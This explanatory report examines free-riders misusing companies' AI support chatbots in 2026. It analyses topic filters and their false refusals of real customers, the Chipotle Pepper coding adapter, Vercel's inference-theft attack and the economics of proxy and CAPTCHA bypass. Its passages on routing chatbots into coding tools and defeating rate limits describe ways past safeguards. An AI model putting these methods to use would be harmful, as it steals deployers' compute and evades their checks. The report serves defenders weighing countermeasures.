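An output check works the same way on the finished answer. Uber uses one model to check both requests and answers. An output check catches disguised requests more easily, because program code looks out of place in a bank's chat window whatever story came with the request. The deployer still pays for a blocked answer, which comes to 5 cents for a 10,000-token program on Claude Haiku 4.5, but the free-rider gets nothing and has little reason to return. The check also has to finish before the user sees anything, so the answer can't appear word by word as the model writes it.

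Using both checks gives each exchange two chances to be wrongly blocked. If each check wrongly blocks 3.6% of legitimate messages and their errors are independent, together they block about 7% of legitimate exchanges. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for government chatbots, estimates a rate of 7.8% for its own stack of filters and calls this unacceptable for public services. It instead lets an alarm from one filter raise a suspicion score without refusing the request, which lowers the estimated rate to below 3%.

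### False alarms when free-riders are rare

Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's traffic is unrelated to its purpose. This figure is only an illustration, because nobody has published the real share for business chatbots. Of 10,000 requests, 200 would be unrelated and 9,800 would come from real customers, so even a low false-alarm rate could flag many real customers' requests.

| Filter | Unrelated requests caught | Customers' requests blocked | Free-riders stopped | Customers turned away | Customers turned away per free-rider stopped |
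|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model (Qwen3-8B), on Uber's broadest test set | 100% | 15% | 200 | 1,470 | 7.4 |
| Uber's filter, on the four imaginary assistants | 93.5% | 3.6% | 187 | 353 | 1.9 |
| Uber's filter, on the same test set as the small model | 95% | 1% | 190 | 98 | 0.5 |
| A hypothetical filter with very few false alarms | 95% | 0.1% | 190 | 10 | 0.05 |

The small model catches every unrelated request and is still the worst choice in the table. In general, if *u* is the unrelated share of traffic, *c* the share of it that the filter catches and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

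customers turned away per free-rider stopped = *f* × (1 − *u*) / (*c* × *u*).

If 2% of users are free-riders, a filter turns away 49 × *f* / *c* customers for each free-rider it catches, where *f* is its false-alarm rate and *c* is the share of free-riders it catches. A filter that catches 95% of free-riders therefore needs a false-alarm rate below about 1.9% just to turn away fewer customers than free-riders.

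The filter is worth using only if it saves more on the jobs it stops than it loses on the customers it turns away. A large coding job costs the deployer about 15 cents on Haiku. If the filter turns away 1.9 customers for each such job it stops, it loses money when a refusal costs the business more than 8 cents on average. If it turns away 0.5 customers per job, the limit is about 29 cents. Most unrelated questions cost far less than a large coding job, which lowers both limits, and a single lost sale could cost more than the filter saves by stopping many free-riders.

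The number of customers turned away per free-rider stopped falls quickly as unrelated requests become more common. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of safeguards for language models, takes 8% as the share of malicious queries in real use. If free-riders sent the same share of requests, Uber's filter at a 3.6% false-alarm rate would turn away 44 customers for every 100 free-riders it stopped. A deployer can create a similar effect by filtering only expensive requests, such as very long messages, which leaves ordinary customers with short questions unaffected. If half of all very long messages came from free-riders, the same filter would turn away one customer for every 26 free-riders it stopped.

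Security researchers have found the same problem in software that detects when an attacker has taken over an AI agent. According to *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector that ranked attacks well in a standard test raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when attacks made up 2% of cases.

### Models with less to offer

Filters don't remove a model's general abilities. A deployer who controls the model's weights can instead train it for one purpose, so that a free-rider who gets past the filters gets little of value from it.

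The simplest way to keep a model to its purpose is to fine-tune it (train it further) on examples of the official task and on unrelated requests paired with a refusal. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) compared this with other methods on a 7-billion-parameter model. In one test, the model's purpose was a mixture of classification and writing tasks, and the unrelated requests used in training came from mathematics and program execution.

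| Method | Legitimate requests refused | Unrelated requests refused, kinds seen in training | Unrelated requests refused, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Circuit breakers are a form of training that scrambles the model's internal values when it reads an unrelated request, so that it can't produce a useful answer. A probe is a small classifier that uses those internal values to decide whether to refuse. Fine-tuning nearly doubled the model's score on its official tasks, and the fine-tuned model refused almost no customers. Fine-tuning did little to prepare the model for new kinds of unrelated requests, but it worked much better when the training examples were more varied.

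When Lei and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 questions for ten invented assistants, its refusal rate for openly unrelated questions fell from 60% to 3%, the opposite of what they intended. A likely reason is that they wanted the model to learn to obey any system prompt, which is harder than learning to keep to one fixed purpose.

Steering changes a model's behavior without retraining it, by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal values as it runs. In *EnSToM* (2025), steering an 8-billion-parameter model raised refusals of unrelated questions from 25% to 65%, but lowered engagement with legitimate questions from 98% to 86%. If 2% of questions were unrelated, the model would turn away about 11 legitimate questions for each unrelated one it refused, up from about 4.

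Refusal training leaves the abilities in the model, where a better disguise might reach them. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, try to remove everything except one subject. Their training makes this quantity as small as possible:

λ × E[log *p*(*x*)] − (1 − λ) × E[log *p*(*y*)]

Here *x* is text that the model generates, *y* is text on the subject it should keep, such as medical instructions and answers, *p* is the probability that the model gives to a text, and E is an average over many texts. λ sets the balance between forgetting and keeping. The second term is ordinary training on medicine. The first lowers the probability of the model's most likely continuations until every next word is equally probable. With four possible words and probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, for example, the average logarithm of the probability is −0.94. With 0.25 for each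 word it is −1.39, the lowest possible value.

The method uses text generated by the model because that text covers whatever the model knows, so nobody has to list what the model should forget. When a request leads to nearly uniform probabilities, the software returns a fixed refusal.

A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 71.3% to 0.4%. Its accuracy on the general exam questions in MMLU fell from 44.2% to 23.1%, about what guessing would achieve. Its medical exam accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 47.5%, and the ratings of its written medical answers hardly changed. The model also kept some abilities close to medicine, including answering questions about biology and health.

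The effect of unlearning does not last if the deployer trains the model again. After further training on 400 general examples, a model that had refused nearly all harmful requests answered about 40% of them, so each update might require another round of unlearning. The deployer also needs weights it can change and machines to run them on, so a shop that rents a model from a provider cannot use this method.

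Any deployer can use a smaller model, which costs less to run no matter who uses it and is less useful to a free-rider, who may already have a better one. But small models are worse at following limits. In tests by Lei and colleagues, Qwen-3 with 1.7 billion parameters refused only 19% of openly unrelated questions, and it also refused 18% of legitimate ones.

### Fixed forms and shorter answers

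Some products need very little free text. A chatbot for order tracking can offer buttons and a field for the order number, and use the model only to pick one of several prepared replies. A free-rider then can't get the chatbot to write a program. The misuse tests in LLMApp-Eval give indirect evidence for this approach, since applications with fixed sequences or formats rarely did unrelated work.

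*Less Is More* (2026) describes a mobile app whose developers made a similar change to improve reliability. The app's model originally chose a word and wrote hints for it. The developers moved the choice of word to prepared lists and cut the fields in the model's reply from seven to two. If each field has an 85% chance of being correct, all seven are correct 32% of the time and both of two are correct 72% of the time. Prepared lists take staff time to write, and customers whose problem isn't on the menu need another way to get help. There seems to be no published measurement of how many of them give up.

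A cap on answer length limits the cost of any single request. At Haiku's prices, a 500-token answer costs a quarter of a cent, and a free-rider who wants 10,000 tokens of code has to make at least 20 requests. A cap on the length of the user's message does the same for input. Software can split a long job and join the pieces, though, and the deployer pays for the system prompt again with each piece, so a cap by itself may not lower the total bill. It helps because the free-rider has to send enough requests to trigger rate limits and bot detection, and because a model writes poorer code when it is given a large program in fragments.

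Caps on length hurt customers with long documents or complicated problems. How much is unclear, because researchers have tested other limits on the form of answers more than caps on length. In *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026), an instruction to hedge every claim, of the kind a legal department might add, reduced the helpfulness of two models by about 26%. An instruction to use simple words and short sentences reduced it by 33% in one model and 50% in the other, though the paper treats those two figures as upper limits because other factors contributed.

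## Chipotle's support chatbot as a free coding assistant, 2026

Pepper, Chipotle's support chatbot, takes burrito orders, a job that buttons and prepared replies could mostly handle. In March 2026, people began posting examples of Pepper writing computer code. Two developers then built a programming tool that ran on it. In April, Chipotle told a reporter that the best-known example was fake. By early June, according to Gizmodo, the company had changed the chatbot so that the developers' tool no longer worked.

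### From a viral post to a coding tool

Chipotle launched its chatbot, Pepper, on Facebook Messenger in June 2020 to take orders (Luna, 2020, *Chipotle Mexican Grill introduces Facebook concierge bot 'Pepper' to take orders*). By 2025, Pepper also answered customers' questions, and Fortune's *How Chipotle uses the cloud to stay on top of mobile app* (2025) presented it as one of the company's uses of AI.

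The wave of posts began on March 6, 2026, when an X user advised people to use Anthropic's Claude for free through Amazon's customer support. Later that month, Nishant Hooda, the chief executive of Docket, showed Chipotle's chatbot, Pepper, answering coding questions in a LinkedIn post. CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026), published on March 24, covered both cases and identified the Amazon chatbot as Rufus, a shopping assistant launched in 2024. It reported that Chipotle had already stopped Pepper from discussing irrelevant subjects but that Rufus still did so.

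The Amazon case is well established because the trade publication CIO.com repeated the experiment for *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (April 9, 2026). The chatbot wrote a program for the Fibonacci sequence, a standard beginner's exercise, and gave a complete recipe for spaghetti bolognese. CIO.com did not establish which model produced the answers, so the claim that it was Claude rests on the post.

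Maksim Soltan, a developer, worked out how the chat window for Pepper, Chipotle's chatbot, communicated with the company's servers and wrote software that let other programs use the same connection. Soltan called the result "free inference via fast food", according to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* Rob Dezendorf, a technologist in Brooklyn, then copied OpenCode, a free coding tool, set Pepper as its default model, added Chipotle's brand colors and named the copy ChipotlAI Max.

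SourcePulse's *chipotlai-max*, a mid-June summary of the project, describes it as about two months old, which puts its start in April. Dezendorf published the code on the website GitHub, where users can bookmark projects by giving them stars. The project had only 63 stars when it reached the front page of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, on June 2, according to Latent Space's *Chipotlai Max* (2026). It had 824 two days later and 1,230 by mid-June.

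Most of these people probably never got any code out of Pepper. By June 4, Gizmodo had reported that Chipotle had modified the chatbot to prevent further use of this kind, though it did not describe the change or give its date. On June 5, Downes (2026), in *ChipotlAI-Max*, quoted the project's description, which still called Pepper live.

### Whether Pepper could really write code

Sally Evans, Chipotle's external communications manager, told CIO.com by email that the viral post was Photoshopped and that "Pepper neither uses gen AI nor has the ability to code." She did not answer when CIO.com asked what Pepper did use and why Chipotle believed the image was fake. The post's apparent author did not reply to CIO.com either.

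The email claims that the image was faked and that the chatbot could not write code. The first claim could be true even if the second is false, since someone may have faked an image of a chatbot that could write code.

There was good reason to be suspicious of pictures. Posts about a McDonald's chatbot named Grimace made the same claim and also spread widely. V8 Global's *The McDonald's AI Story Was Fake*, which retells a Fast Company report, states that McDonald's investigated and found no evidence that the incident had happened. The article is a weak source because it dates the McDonald's posts to late 2024 but also places them a month after the Chipotle posts, which appeared in March 2026. It also treats the Chipotle image as a confirmed fake without citing evidence. Hooda also stood to gain from the attention, because Docket sells tools for testing customer-service chatbots.

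The claim that Pepper could not write code is harder to accept. CX Foundation, citing no named source, reported a fix two weeks before Chipotle's denial, and a chatbot that had never written code would not have needed one. Soltan's ChipotlAI Max depended on Pepper's ability to produce code, and anyone could download it and try it, so a hoax would have been much easier to expose than a doctored screenshot. According to the Korean site devday.kr, which summarized the online debate, the project's own team announced that Chipotle had patched Pepper.

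The software that reportedly runs Pepper is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Gizmodo and the project both identify it as Amelia, a conversation system from IPsoft. Older systems of this type match a customer's words to prepared replies and could not write a new program. But the voice-software company SoundHound bought Amelia in 2024, and destinationCRM's *SoundHound Connects Users to Companies With Customized Conversational Experiences* (2024) described the deal as an expansion of SoundHound's generative AI for customer service. An Amelia chatbot could therefore have used a language model in 2026.

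Pepper probably wrote code for part of the spring, despite Chipotle's statement that it could not. It is unclear whether someone altered the image in the viral post. Gizmodo relied on the developers' account and did not describe a test of its own, and neither side seems to have published logs that would settle the matter. If CX Foundation was right about a fix in March, either the fix did not stop Soltan's software or Chipotle later reopened the gap by accident.

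### What changes when a program does the asking

A person who asks a support chatbot for code has to type the request, read the reply and copy the code into an editor. This takes a few minutes for each small piece of work, so the person's typing speed and patience limit how much the deployer loses.

Soltan's software was an adapter, which presents a chatbot or web product as a standard programming interface so that other programs can use it as a general model. It ran on the user's own computer. When the coding tool OpenCode sent a request in the format that commercial providers use, the adapter sent it to Pepper as a chat message and returned the reply in the form OpenCode expected. OpenCode could then treat Pepper like any model with a paid subscription. Lockhart (2026), in *They Charge for Guac but Give Away AI*, pointed out that this put the chatbot inside programmers' editors.

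OpenCode is also an agent that works in a loop. It sends the model a task along with some of the user's code, and the model replies with an action, such as opening a file or changing a line. OpenCode carries out the action and sends back the result to get the next one. A language model retains nothing between requests, so each request must include the text of earlier rounds, and the input grows as the job goes on.

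Suppose the chatbot's system prompt is 2,000 tokens long, the tool starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each round adds 1,500 tokens to the conversation. The first round then uses 7,000 input tokens and the eighth uses 17,500. The eight rounds together use 98,000 input tokens, even though the user typed only one sentence. If the model writes 500 tokens each round, the output totals 4,000 tokens.

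The total of 102,000 tokens is about 28 times the average support conversation in Anthropic's billing guide. According to Thoughtworks' *The token bleed*, the research firm Gartner estimates that agents' tasks use five to thirty times as many tokens as an equivalent chatbot exchange, so this ratio is near the top of that range.

A programmer may start dozens of such jobs a day. Willison (2026) noted in *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* that by early June 2026, Uber had limited its employees to $1,500 of tokens a month for each AI coding tool. Few programmers would reach such a limit, but it indicates how much a heavy user can consume. SourcePulse describes the Pepper adapter as rate-limited, with a pool size of five. This restricted how much each copy of the software could use the chatbot, but not how many copies could run.

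### Two kinds of exchange at current prices

CIO.com based its warning on a comparison by Nik Kale, a member of the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group. Kale estimated that a customer who asks about an order or opening hours uses 200 to 300 tokens, while someone who asks for a short Python program uses more than 2,000. Kale concluded that a coding session costs about ten times as much.

Including the system prompt makes the ratio smaller, because the deployer pays for that text in both cases. The table is based on a 2,000-token system prompt, a 50-token question, and prices from Anthropic's August 2026 list and its Fable 5.2 announcement. The last row shows the eight-round job from the example above.

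| Exchange | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost on Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cost on Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about an order | 2,050 | 200 | 0.3 cents | 2.4 cents |
| Request for a short program | 2,050 | 2,000 | 1.2 cents | 9.6 cents |
| Coding agent's job, eight rounds | 98,000 | 4,000 | 11.8 cents | 94 cents |

A typed request for code costs about four times as much as an ordinary question, and the agent's job costs about 39 times as much. The discount for recently stored text would lower all of these costs, especially the agent's, because most of its input is repeated.

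Kale warned that if 5% of a chatbot's traffic came from freeloaders, they could "blow a material hole" in the AI budget. Suppose a shop's chatbot handles 100,000 exchanges a month on Haiku. If 5,000 of them are typed requests for code, those requests cost $60 out of a total bill of $350. If the 5,000 are agents' jobs, they cost $590 out of $880. Most businesses would not notice the $60. The $590 more than doubles the bill, but the total is still less than many shops spend on their websites. Only a more expensive model or much heavier use would do serious damage.

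Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, made a similar estimate in the CIO.com article, saying that if 5 to 8% of queries are unrelated or unusually complex, they can account for a quarter or more of the spending. At the prices in the table, typed coding requests would account for 17% of the bill if they made up 5% of queries and 26% if they made up 8%, so the arithmetic is roughly right. But neither Gogia nor Kale offered evidence that such queries make up anywhere near 5% of traffic.

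### Whether companies should care

Justin St-Maurice of Info-Tech Research Group doubted in the same article that many people would bother, since they could use a free ChatGPT account. Kale replied that free accounts soon run into limits, whereas company chatbots have none and run more capable models. St-Maurice's argument is more convincing for a single typed question, because any free chat service can write a Fibonacci program more conveniently than a shop's chatbot. Kale's reply applies better to people who want to run a coding agent all day. Dezendorf told Gizmodo that the project began as a joke but caught on because programmers want more AI than they can afford. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, starts at $20 a month and costs much more with heavy use.

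Using Pepper would save money only if its code were good enough, and nobody seems to have published a test of it. A coding agent that makes mistakes needs further rounds to correct them, and an hour of repairs would cost someone on a programmer's wages more than $20.

The deployer may also not pay for the unauthorized use. Nader Henein, an analyst at Gartner, told CIO.com that most large organizations either have flat-rate plans or run their models themselves, so he doubted that freeloaders would "break the bank". Under a flat rate, extra requests cost the deployer nothing until it reaches the plan's limits, and the provider pays for the computing. A company that uses its own machines loses capacity, which matters only when the machines are busy.

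Some vendors of support chatbots charge per conversation instead of per token, so the deployer's bill depends on the number of conversations rather than their length. At $1 per conversation, a typed request for a short program would cost the deployer more than 80 times the price of its tokens on Haiku. An agent's job would also cost $1 if the adapter kept all eight rounds in one conversation, and the vendor would lose money if the agent continued long enough. If the adapter opened a new conversation for each round, the deployer would pay $8.

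*This problem might not need a solution* (2026), a Computerworld column published a day after the CIO.com article, argued that companies might do best to ignore the thieves. According to the column, every remedy has major downsides, the misuse may be rare, and a chatbot that can handle complicated questions may win loyal customers. It gives the example of a customer who has booked a table for twelve, pastes in a long list of allergies and dietary rules, and asks which dishes everyone can eat.

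The example shows why free-riders are hard to recognize by token use, one of the signals Kale recommends watching. If the restaurant's ingredient lists take 20,000 tokens and the answer takes 2,000, the host's question costs about 3 cents on Haiku, two and a half times as much as a typed request for code. A limit low enough to stop the programmer would therefore also stop the host.

The column's advice suits typed questions, for which a filter that turned away even a few real customers could easily cost more than $60 a month. It suits adapters less well, because supplying one heavy user with $1,500 of tokens a month would cost as much as answering about 490,000 ordinary questions on Haiku. But adapters are also easier to catch, because their users send far more text than a customer planning a dinner. A generous daily allowance for each visitor would stop them without affecting customers.

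Gogia argued that this kind of misuse is hard for a deployer to notice because it slowly raises the cost and length of the average session rather than causing a sudden spike. He said most companies track the number of conversations and the total cost, but few can tell which part of the cost came from customers.

### Whether it is a crime

After ChipotlAI Max spread in June, some people suggested online that it violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the American computer-misuse law that might also cover the reprogramming of image classifiers. The CFAA makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to "exceed authorized access", but does not explain either phrase. In *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025), EFF, a digital-rights group that campaigns to narrow the law, points out that Congress passed it in 1986, when the internet had about 2,000 computers,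 and that courts have disagreed about what it covers.

The lawyers Gizmodo interviewed thought a violation was highly unlikely because Pepper is free and open to the public. Joseph DeMarco, a digital privacy and cybercrime lawyer, said the developers had not hacked anything or guessed any passwords. He compared their conduct to taking too many free samples at a Costco cheese display.

The Supreme Court's ruling in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) supports this view. The Court held that a police officer who took money to look up a license plate had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database and the law concerns which parts of a computer a person may enter, not their reasons for entering. By the same logic, a visitor who may ask Pepper about burritos does not exceed authorized access by asking about Python. The argument is weaker for anyone who gets around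 a technical barrier, so a person who bypassed the change Chipotle made to Pepper would be in a worse legal position than Soltan and Dezendorf.

A company can also sue under the CFAA, usually by showing a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. On Haiku, token costs would reach that amount after about 42,000 of the agent's jobs in the table. The cost of repairs might matter more, because a few days of engineers' time could exceed $5,000. Whether such repairs count as a loss is disputed. *Shooting the Messenger* (Pfefferkorn, 2022) examines this question for the cost of fixing a flaw that someone has disclosed. Chipotle would also have to prove that the access was unauthorized.

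### Breach of terms and the invitation to copy

Chipotle has a more direct argument under contract law. Its terms of use forbid users to modify its services except as reasonably necessary to use them for their intended purpose. Yafit Lev-Aritz, a law professor at Baruch College, told Gizmodo that building software to route the chatbot into a coding tool has nothing to do with customer support.

Website terms do not always bind people who had no reason to know about them, but Dezendorf would have difficulty using this defense. His project page predicted that Chipotle would probably sue and added "Worth it." He told Gizmodo that the scheme was "definitely not legal".

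Chipotle would find it harder to show what it lost. Damages for breach of contract normally compensate for actual harm, which Lev-Aritz thought was difficult to quantify when a service is open to everyone and the misuse barely affects the company's costs. A court could also order the developers to stop, which may be worth more to a company than recovering the price of the tokens. A contract claim can be strong even when a hacking claim is weak. In 2022 an appeals court indicated that the data company hiQ Labs probably did not violate the CFAA by collecting public LinkedIn profiles, but later that year a trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

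Lev-Aritz thought the project's greatest legal risk came from inviting people to extend it. Its page explained how to build adapters for other companies' chatbots, including those of Lowe's, Home Depot, Sephora and Expedia, and asked people to contribute them. The invitation is evidence of intent, which could strengthen a case under the CFAA, although it would not by itself make the access unauthorized. In Lev-Aritz's view, each person who contributes an adapter also joins the scheme, and each company added to the list is another potential plaintiff that might sue to make an example of someone.

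The invitation seems to have attracted few contributors. In the 30 days before SourcePulse summarized the project in mid-June, it gained 1,184 stars but received only one pull request (a proposal to add or change code). Dezendorf was more cautious when a reporter asked about the risks, and advised people not to copy him. He had hoped that Chipotle would find the project funny and offer a marketing deal, but the company had not contacted him.

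Chipotle had not sued by June 4, and there appears to be no public record of a lawsuit or ruling over ChipotlAI Max since then. The company had little reason to go to court after it changed Pepper, because the change had already done everything a court order to stop would have done.

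## An automated attack on Vercel's documentation chatbot, April 2026

Vercel hosts websites and web applications for other companies and runs a chatbot that answers questions about its documentation. On April 12, 2026, traffic to the chatbot rose to about ten times its normal volume. Programs sent the extra requests through so many home internet connections that Vercel's limits on requests from each IP address had no effect. Nobody reported traffic on this scale from ChipotlAI Max, the coding tool that ran on Chipotle's chatbot.

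### Vercel's account

Vercel described the attack in a May 2026 article on what it calls inference theft. Vercel counted hundreds of thousands of bot requests over two days, with traffic peaking at 1,300 requests a minute. The chatbot ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and Vercel calculated that the peak rate would have cost more than $10,000 a day. The company credits its own bot-detection product, BotID, with blocking more than 10,000 requests in the first minutes and returning traffic to normal within 24 hours.

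The $10,000 is a projection, not an actual loss. At 1,300 requests a minute, or 1.87 million a day, each request would have cost about half a cent. On Haiku 4.5, that covers roughly 2,800 input tokens and 500 output tokens. Two full days at the peak rate would have meant 3.7 million requests, so traffic must have been far below the peak most of the time. If the model had answered 200,000 to 900,000 bot requests, the bill would have been about $1,100 to $4,800. Vercel did not state how many requests got through before the blocking took effect, and the actual loss may have been much smaller.

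Vercel also did not publish the bots' prompts or identify who sent them. It treats the attack as theft, probably for resale, but a flood of requests meant only to run up Vercel's bill would look the same in these figures.

Vercel has a commercial interest in the story because it sells BotID, the defense it credits. It charges Pro customers $1 per 1,000 checks for deep analysis, the version of BotID it used. No one else appears to have published an account of the attack. The attack was separate from the breach reported a week later, in which hackers entered Vercel's internal systems through another company's AI tool, according to OECD's *Vercel Breach via Compromised AI Tool Exposes Crypto Projects to Security Risks* (2026).

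Others have described the same kind of abuse. Lenhard recalled in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (2026) working on a service that connects applications to language models, where abusers first exploited the free credits and then the support chatbot. WorkOS's *LLM token theft* (2026) describes people running coding tasks through a customer-support bot, though WorkOS sells protection against such abuse too.

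### Why address limits and logins failed

A rate limit per address stops a heavy user only if they keep the same address. Residential proxies get around it by passing each request through someone's home connection. If the attackers had used 10,000 addresses, each would have sent about eight requests an hour at the peak. A limit of ten an hour would have blocked none of them. A limit of five would have blocked some until the attackers added another 5,600 addresses, but it would also have blocked a developer who asked six questions in an hour.

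Addresses are available on that scale. GreyNoise, a security firm that monitors attack traffic, reports that a single proxy network, IPIDEA, had 9 to 11 million proxies active each day before Google disrupted it in January 2026. In 90 days of traffic, GreyNoise saw 78% of residential addresses no more than twice, so a list of bad addresses is out of date almost as soon as it is compiled. The data cover attacks on network equipment, not chatbots. GreyNoise's *The Invisible Army* also cites an outside check that found 38% of the supposedly residential machines were servers or scanners.

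Limits on each IP address still stop careless attackers. Vercel's *How Nous Research used BotID to block automated abuse at scale* describes an attack on the free chat service of Nous Research, an AI lab, in which five or six addresses generated most of the load.

Logins had already failed to stop abuse at Nous. During an earlier week of free access, scripts had spread their requests across thousands of fake accounts, even though the sign-up page had a captcha. A login shows which account sent a request, but bulk sign-ups make accounts easy to get. An adapter like the one for Chipotle's chatbot weakens the login further, because the attacker's customers sign in to the adapter and the victim sees only the accounts that the attacker supplies.

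### Profit on each call

An attacker has to pay to get past a sign-up captcha only once. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) surveys seven services that sell passes through such checks for $0.10 to $5 per 1,000. Even the most expensive pass costs half a cent, which adds 0.0005 cents per call if it opens a session of 1,000 calls. Vercel therefore argues that the check should run on every request.

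The attacker's profit on a call is

*r* − *q* − *b* / *k*,

where *r* is the resale price of the call, *q* is the cost of sending it through a proxy, *b* is the cost of getting past the check once, and *k* is the number of calls that one pass allows. A check on every request makes *k* equal to 1. The formula leaves out the one-time cost of building the adapter, which matters little over hundreds of thousands of calls.

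Vercel estimates that thieves can resell stolen output at 5 to 10% of the list price. At that rate, the half-cent Haiku call would bring in about 0.03 to 0.05 cents. Vercel also gives the example of a request to an agent on a top model, which can cost $2 and would resell for 10 to 20 cents. On Claude Fable 5.2, for instance, 200,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens cost $2.

Proxy services usually charge by the amount of data. The table assumes a price of $2 per gigabyte, with 20 kilobytes of traffic for the Haiku call and 840 kilobytes for the agent request. Amounts in the table are in cents, and negative numbers are losses.

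| | Haiku chatbot call | $2 agent request |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the victim | 0.53 | 200 |
| Resale price *r* | 0.027 to 0.053 | 10 to 20 |
| Proxy cost *q* | 0.004 | 0.17 |
| Profit with a 0.5-cent pass for every 1,000 calls | 0.022 to 0.049 | 9.8 to 19.8 |
| Profit with a 0.1-cent pass for every call | −0.077 to −0.051 | 9.7 to 19.7 |
| Profit with a 0.5-cent pass for every call | −0.48 to −0.45 | 9.3 to 19.3 |

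Vercel's argument mostly holds for the Haiku call. A thief who has to buy a pass for each call loses money unless the pass costs less than about 0.05 cents. The cheapest passes in the survey cost 0.01 cents, but the service that sells them supports few kinds of check.

Vercel goes further and claims that defeating a check on every call isn't worth the cost "even at high inference prices". At the prices Ousat and colleagues found, this is wrong for the agent request, because a more expensive model raises the thief's income without raising the price of a pass. To make the $2 request unprofitable, a pass would have to cost between 10 and 20 cents, which is 20 to 40 times the highest price in the survey. The request would still be profitable if access were resold at a deeper discount. The ten cheapest resale services, or relays, in Lenhard's ranking charge about 2 to 6% of list price, which would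 bring in at least 4 cents for the $2 request.

Someone who wants the output for their own work can afford to pay more than a reseller can. If the Haiku answer is as good to them as one they would have bought, it is worth the full half cent, and nearly every pass in the survey costs less than that. But the chatbot's system prompt probably makes its answers less useful than those from a direct call, so the margin is thin.

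### How hard the checks are to pass

The cost of getting past a check also depends on how often the passes work. Ousat and colleagues ran 100 trials on their own websites for each of the seven services and each type of check. The services solved ordinary image puzzles and checkboxes every time. They did much worse against reCAPTCHA v3, a Google product that shows no puzzle and silently scores each visitor. On average 23% of the passes for it worked, and three of the services never succeeded. If a thief pays half a cent per attempt and 23% succeed, each success costs about 2.2 cents. That would make reselling Haiku calls unprofitable but leave most of the profit on a $2 request.

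The same paper found that some automated browsers, once they had acquired a trusted identity, passed the invisible check reCAPTCHA v3 in at least 18 of 20 attempts. The check then added no measurable cost to each attempt, so *b* / *k* is close to zero in this situation even though the check runs every time. The trials were small, and a single identity sending 1,300 requests a minute would be conspicuous, so the result doesn't show that an attack as large as the one on Vercel could work this way.

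AI models can also solve puzzles without a paid service. *COGNITION* (2025) found that many common types cost less than 10 cents per success, while six hard types cost 10 to 100 times as much. *Robot Visions* (2026) reports breaking Google's image puzzles with models that run on an ordinary computer and cost nothing per query. Some puzzles were still hard enough to stop AI models early in 2026. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026), people solved 98.8% of a new set and GPT-5.2 solved 5.9%, though stronger models have appeared since. Each puzzle took a person 31 seconds, so a customer who had to solve one for each of five questions would spend more than two and a half minutes on puzzles.

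Ousat and colleagues did not test BotID, and no independent test of it seems to exist. Kasada, the security company that provides BotID's deep analysis, has described services that sell valid passes, which let a bot use a new one for every request. At one large retailer, over several hours, 95 to 99% of the unwanted bot traffic came through such services. Kasada claims it resists them by constantly changing its checks, which would raise *b*, but it gives no price for a pass through its own system.

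Vercel's *BotID Deep Analysis catches a sophisticated bot network in real-time* describes an attack that BotID missed at first. A customer's traffic rose by 500% one October morning, and for about five minutes BotID classified the new visitors as human. It then detected the same 40 to 45 browser profiles appearing at many proxy addresses, made those visitors repeat the check and began blocking them. The attack traffic stopped ten minutes after it started. At the rate and price of the April attack, five minutes of missed bots would cost about $35.

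Each request had looked normal, but a pattern across requests exposed the bots. Pope similarly argues in *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence*, an announcement from Vercel's competitor Cloudflare, that a defense can't detect a distributed attack if it examines each request separately. Pope also expects determined attackers to get past any detector eventually, and recommends making each success short-lived and expensive.

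A check also does not have to run on every request. *How to protect your AI endpoints with Vercel BotID* (Sabic, 2026) attributes Nous Research's recovery to checks on every request, but in Vercel's own account of the case, the chat page repeated the check periodically and the server accepted requests for a short time after each success. When a new attack raised traffic by 3,000%, Nous's computing use stayed steady, and the attackers gave up after two hours. A short window keeps *k* small, which may be enough if each call is cheap.

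Vercel charges for every check, including those that identify a bot, so the number of checks also matters to the defender. At the peak rate of the April attack, a customer would pay about $1,870 a day for checks at the list price to avoid $10,000 in model costs. With a cheaper model, the check can cost more than the answer. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* prices the model at a tenth of Haiku 4.5's rate for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. At that rate, the half-cent call would cost 0.05 cents, half the price of the check.

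Cheaper models also make theft less profitable, because a buyer can now get Haiku 5.5 legitimately for about what a reseller would have charged for stolen Haiku 4.5. The chatbots most worth stealing from are therefore those that run expensive models or let visitors control the prompt. Vercel considers AI playgrounds, web pages where people try out models, the most exposed, because the visitor can often choose the model and its settings.

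### Budgets, caps and warning signs

Bot detection does not stop a person from typing coding questions into a support chatbot, so *Inference Theft*, an article for developers by Willis, recommends combining it with limits on what each user can spend. An ordinary rate limit caps the number of requests but not their cost. In Willis's example, a user who stays within a limit of 90 requests a minute, at 30 cents each, runs up a bill of nearly $39,000 a day.

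A token budget tracks cost directly. The software adds up the tokens each user has used and checks the total before it calls the model. Willis suggests warning users who approach the budget, moving them to a cheaper model when they reach it, and delaying or refusing requests beyond it. One of the sample budgets gives a free user 50,000 tokens a day, which covers about 13 average support conversations but only half of the coding agent's eight-round job in the Chipotle example. On Haiku 4.5, this budget limits the loss from one user to between 5 and 25 cents a day.

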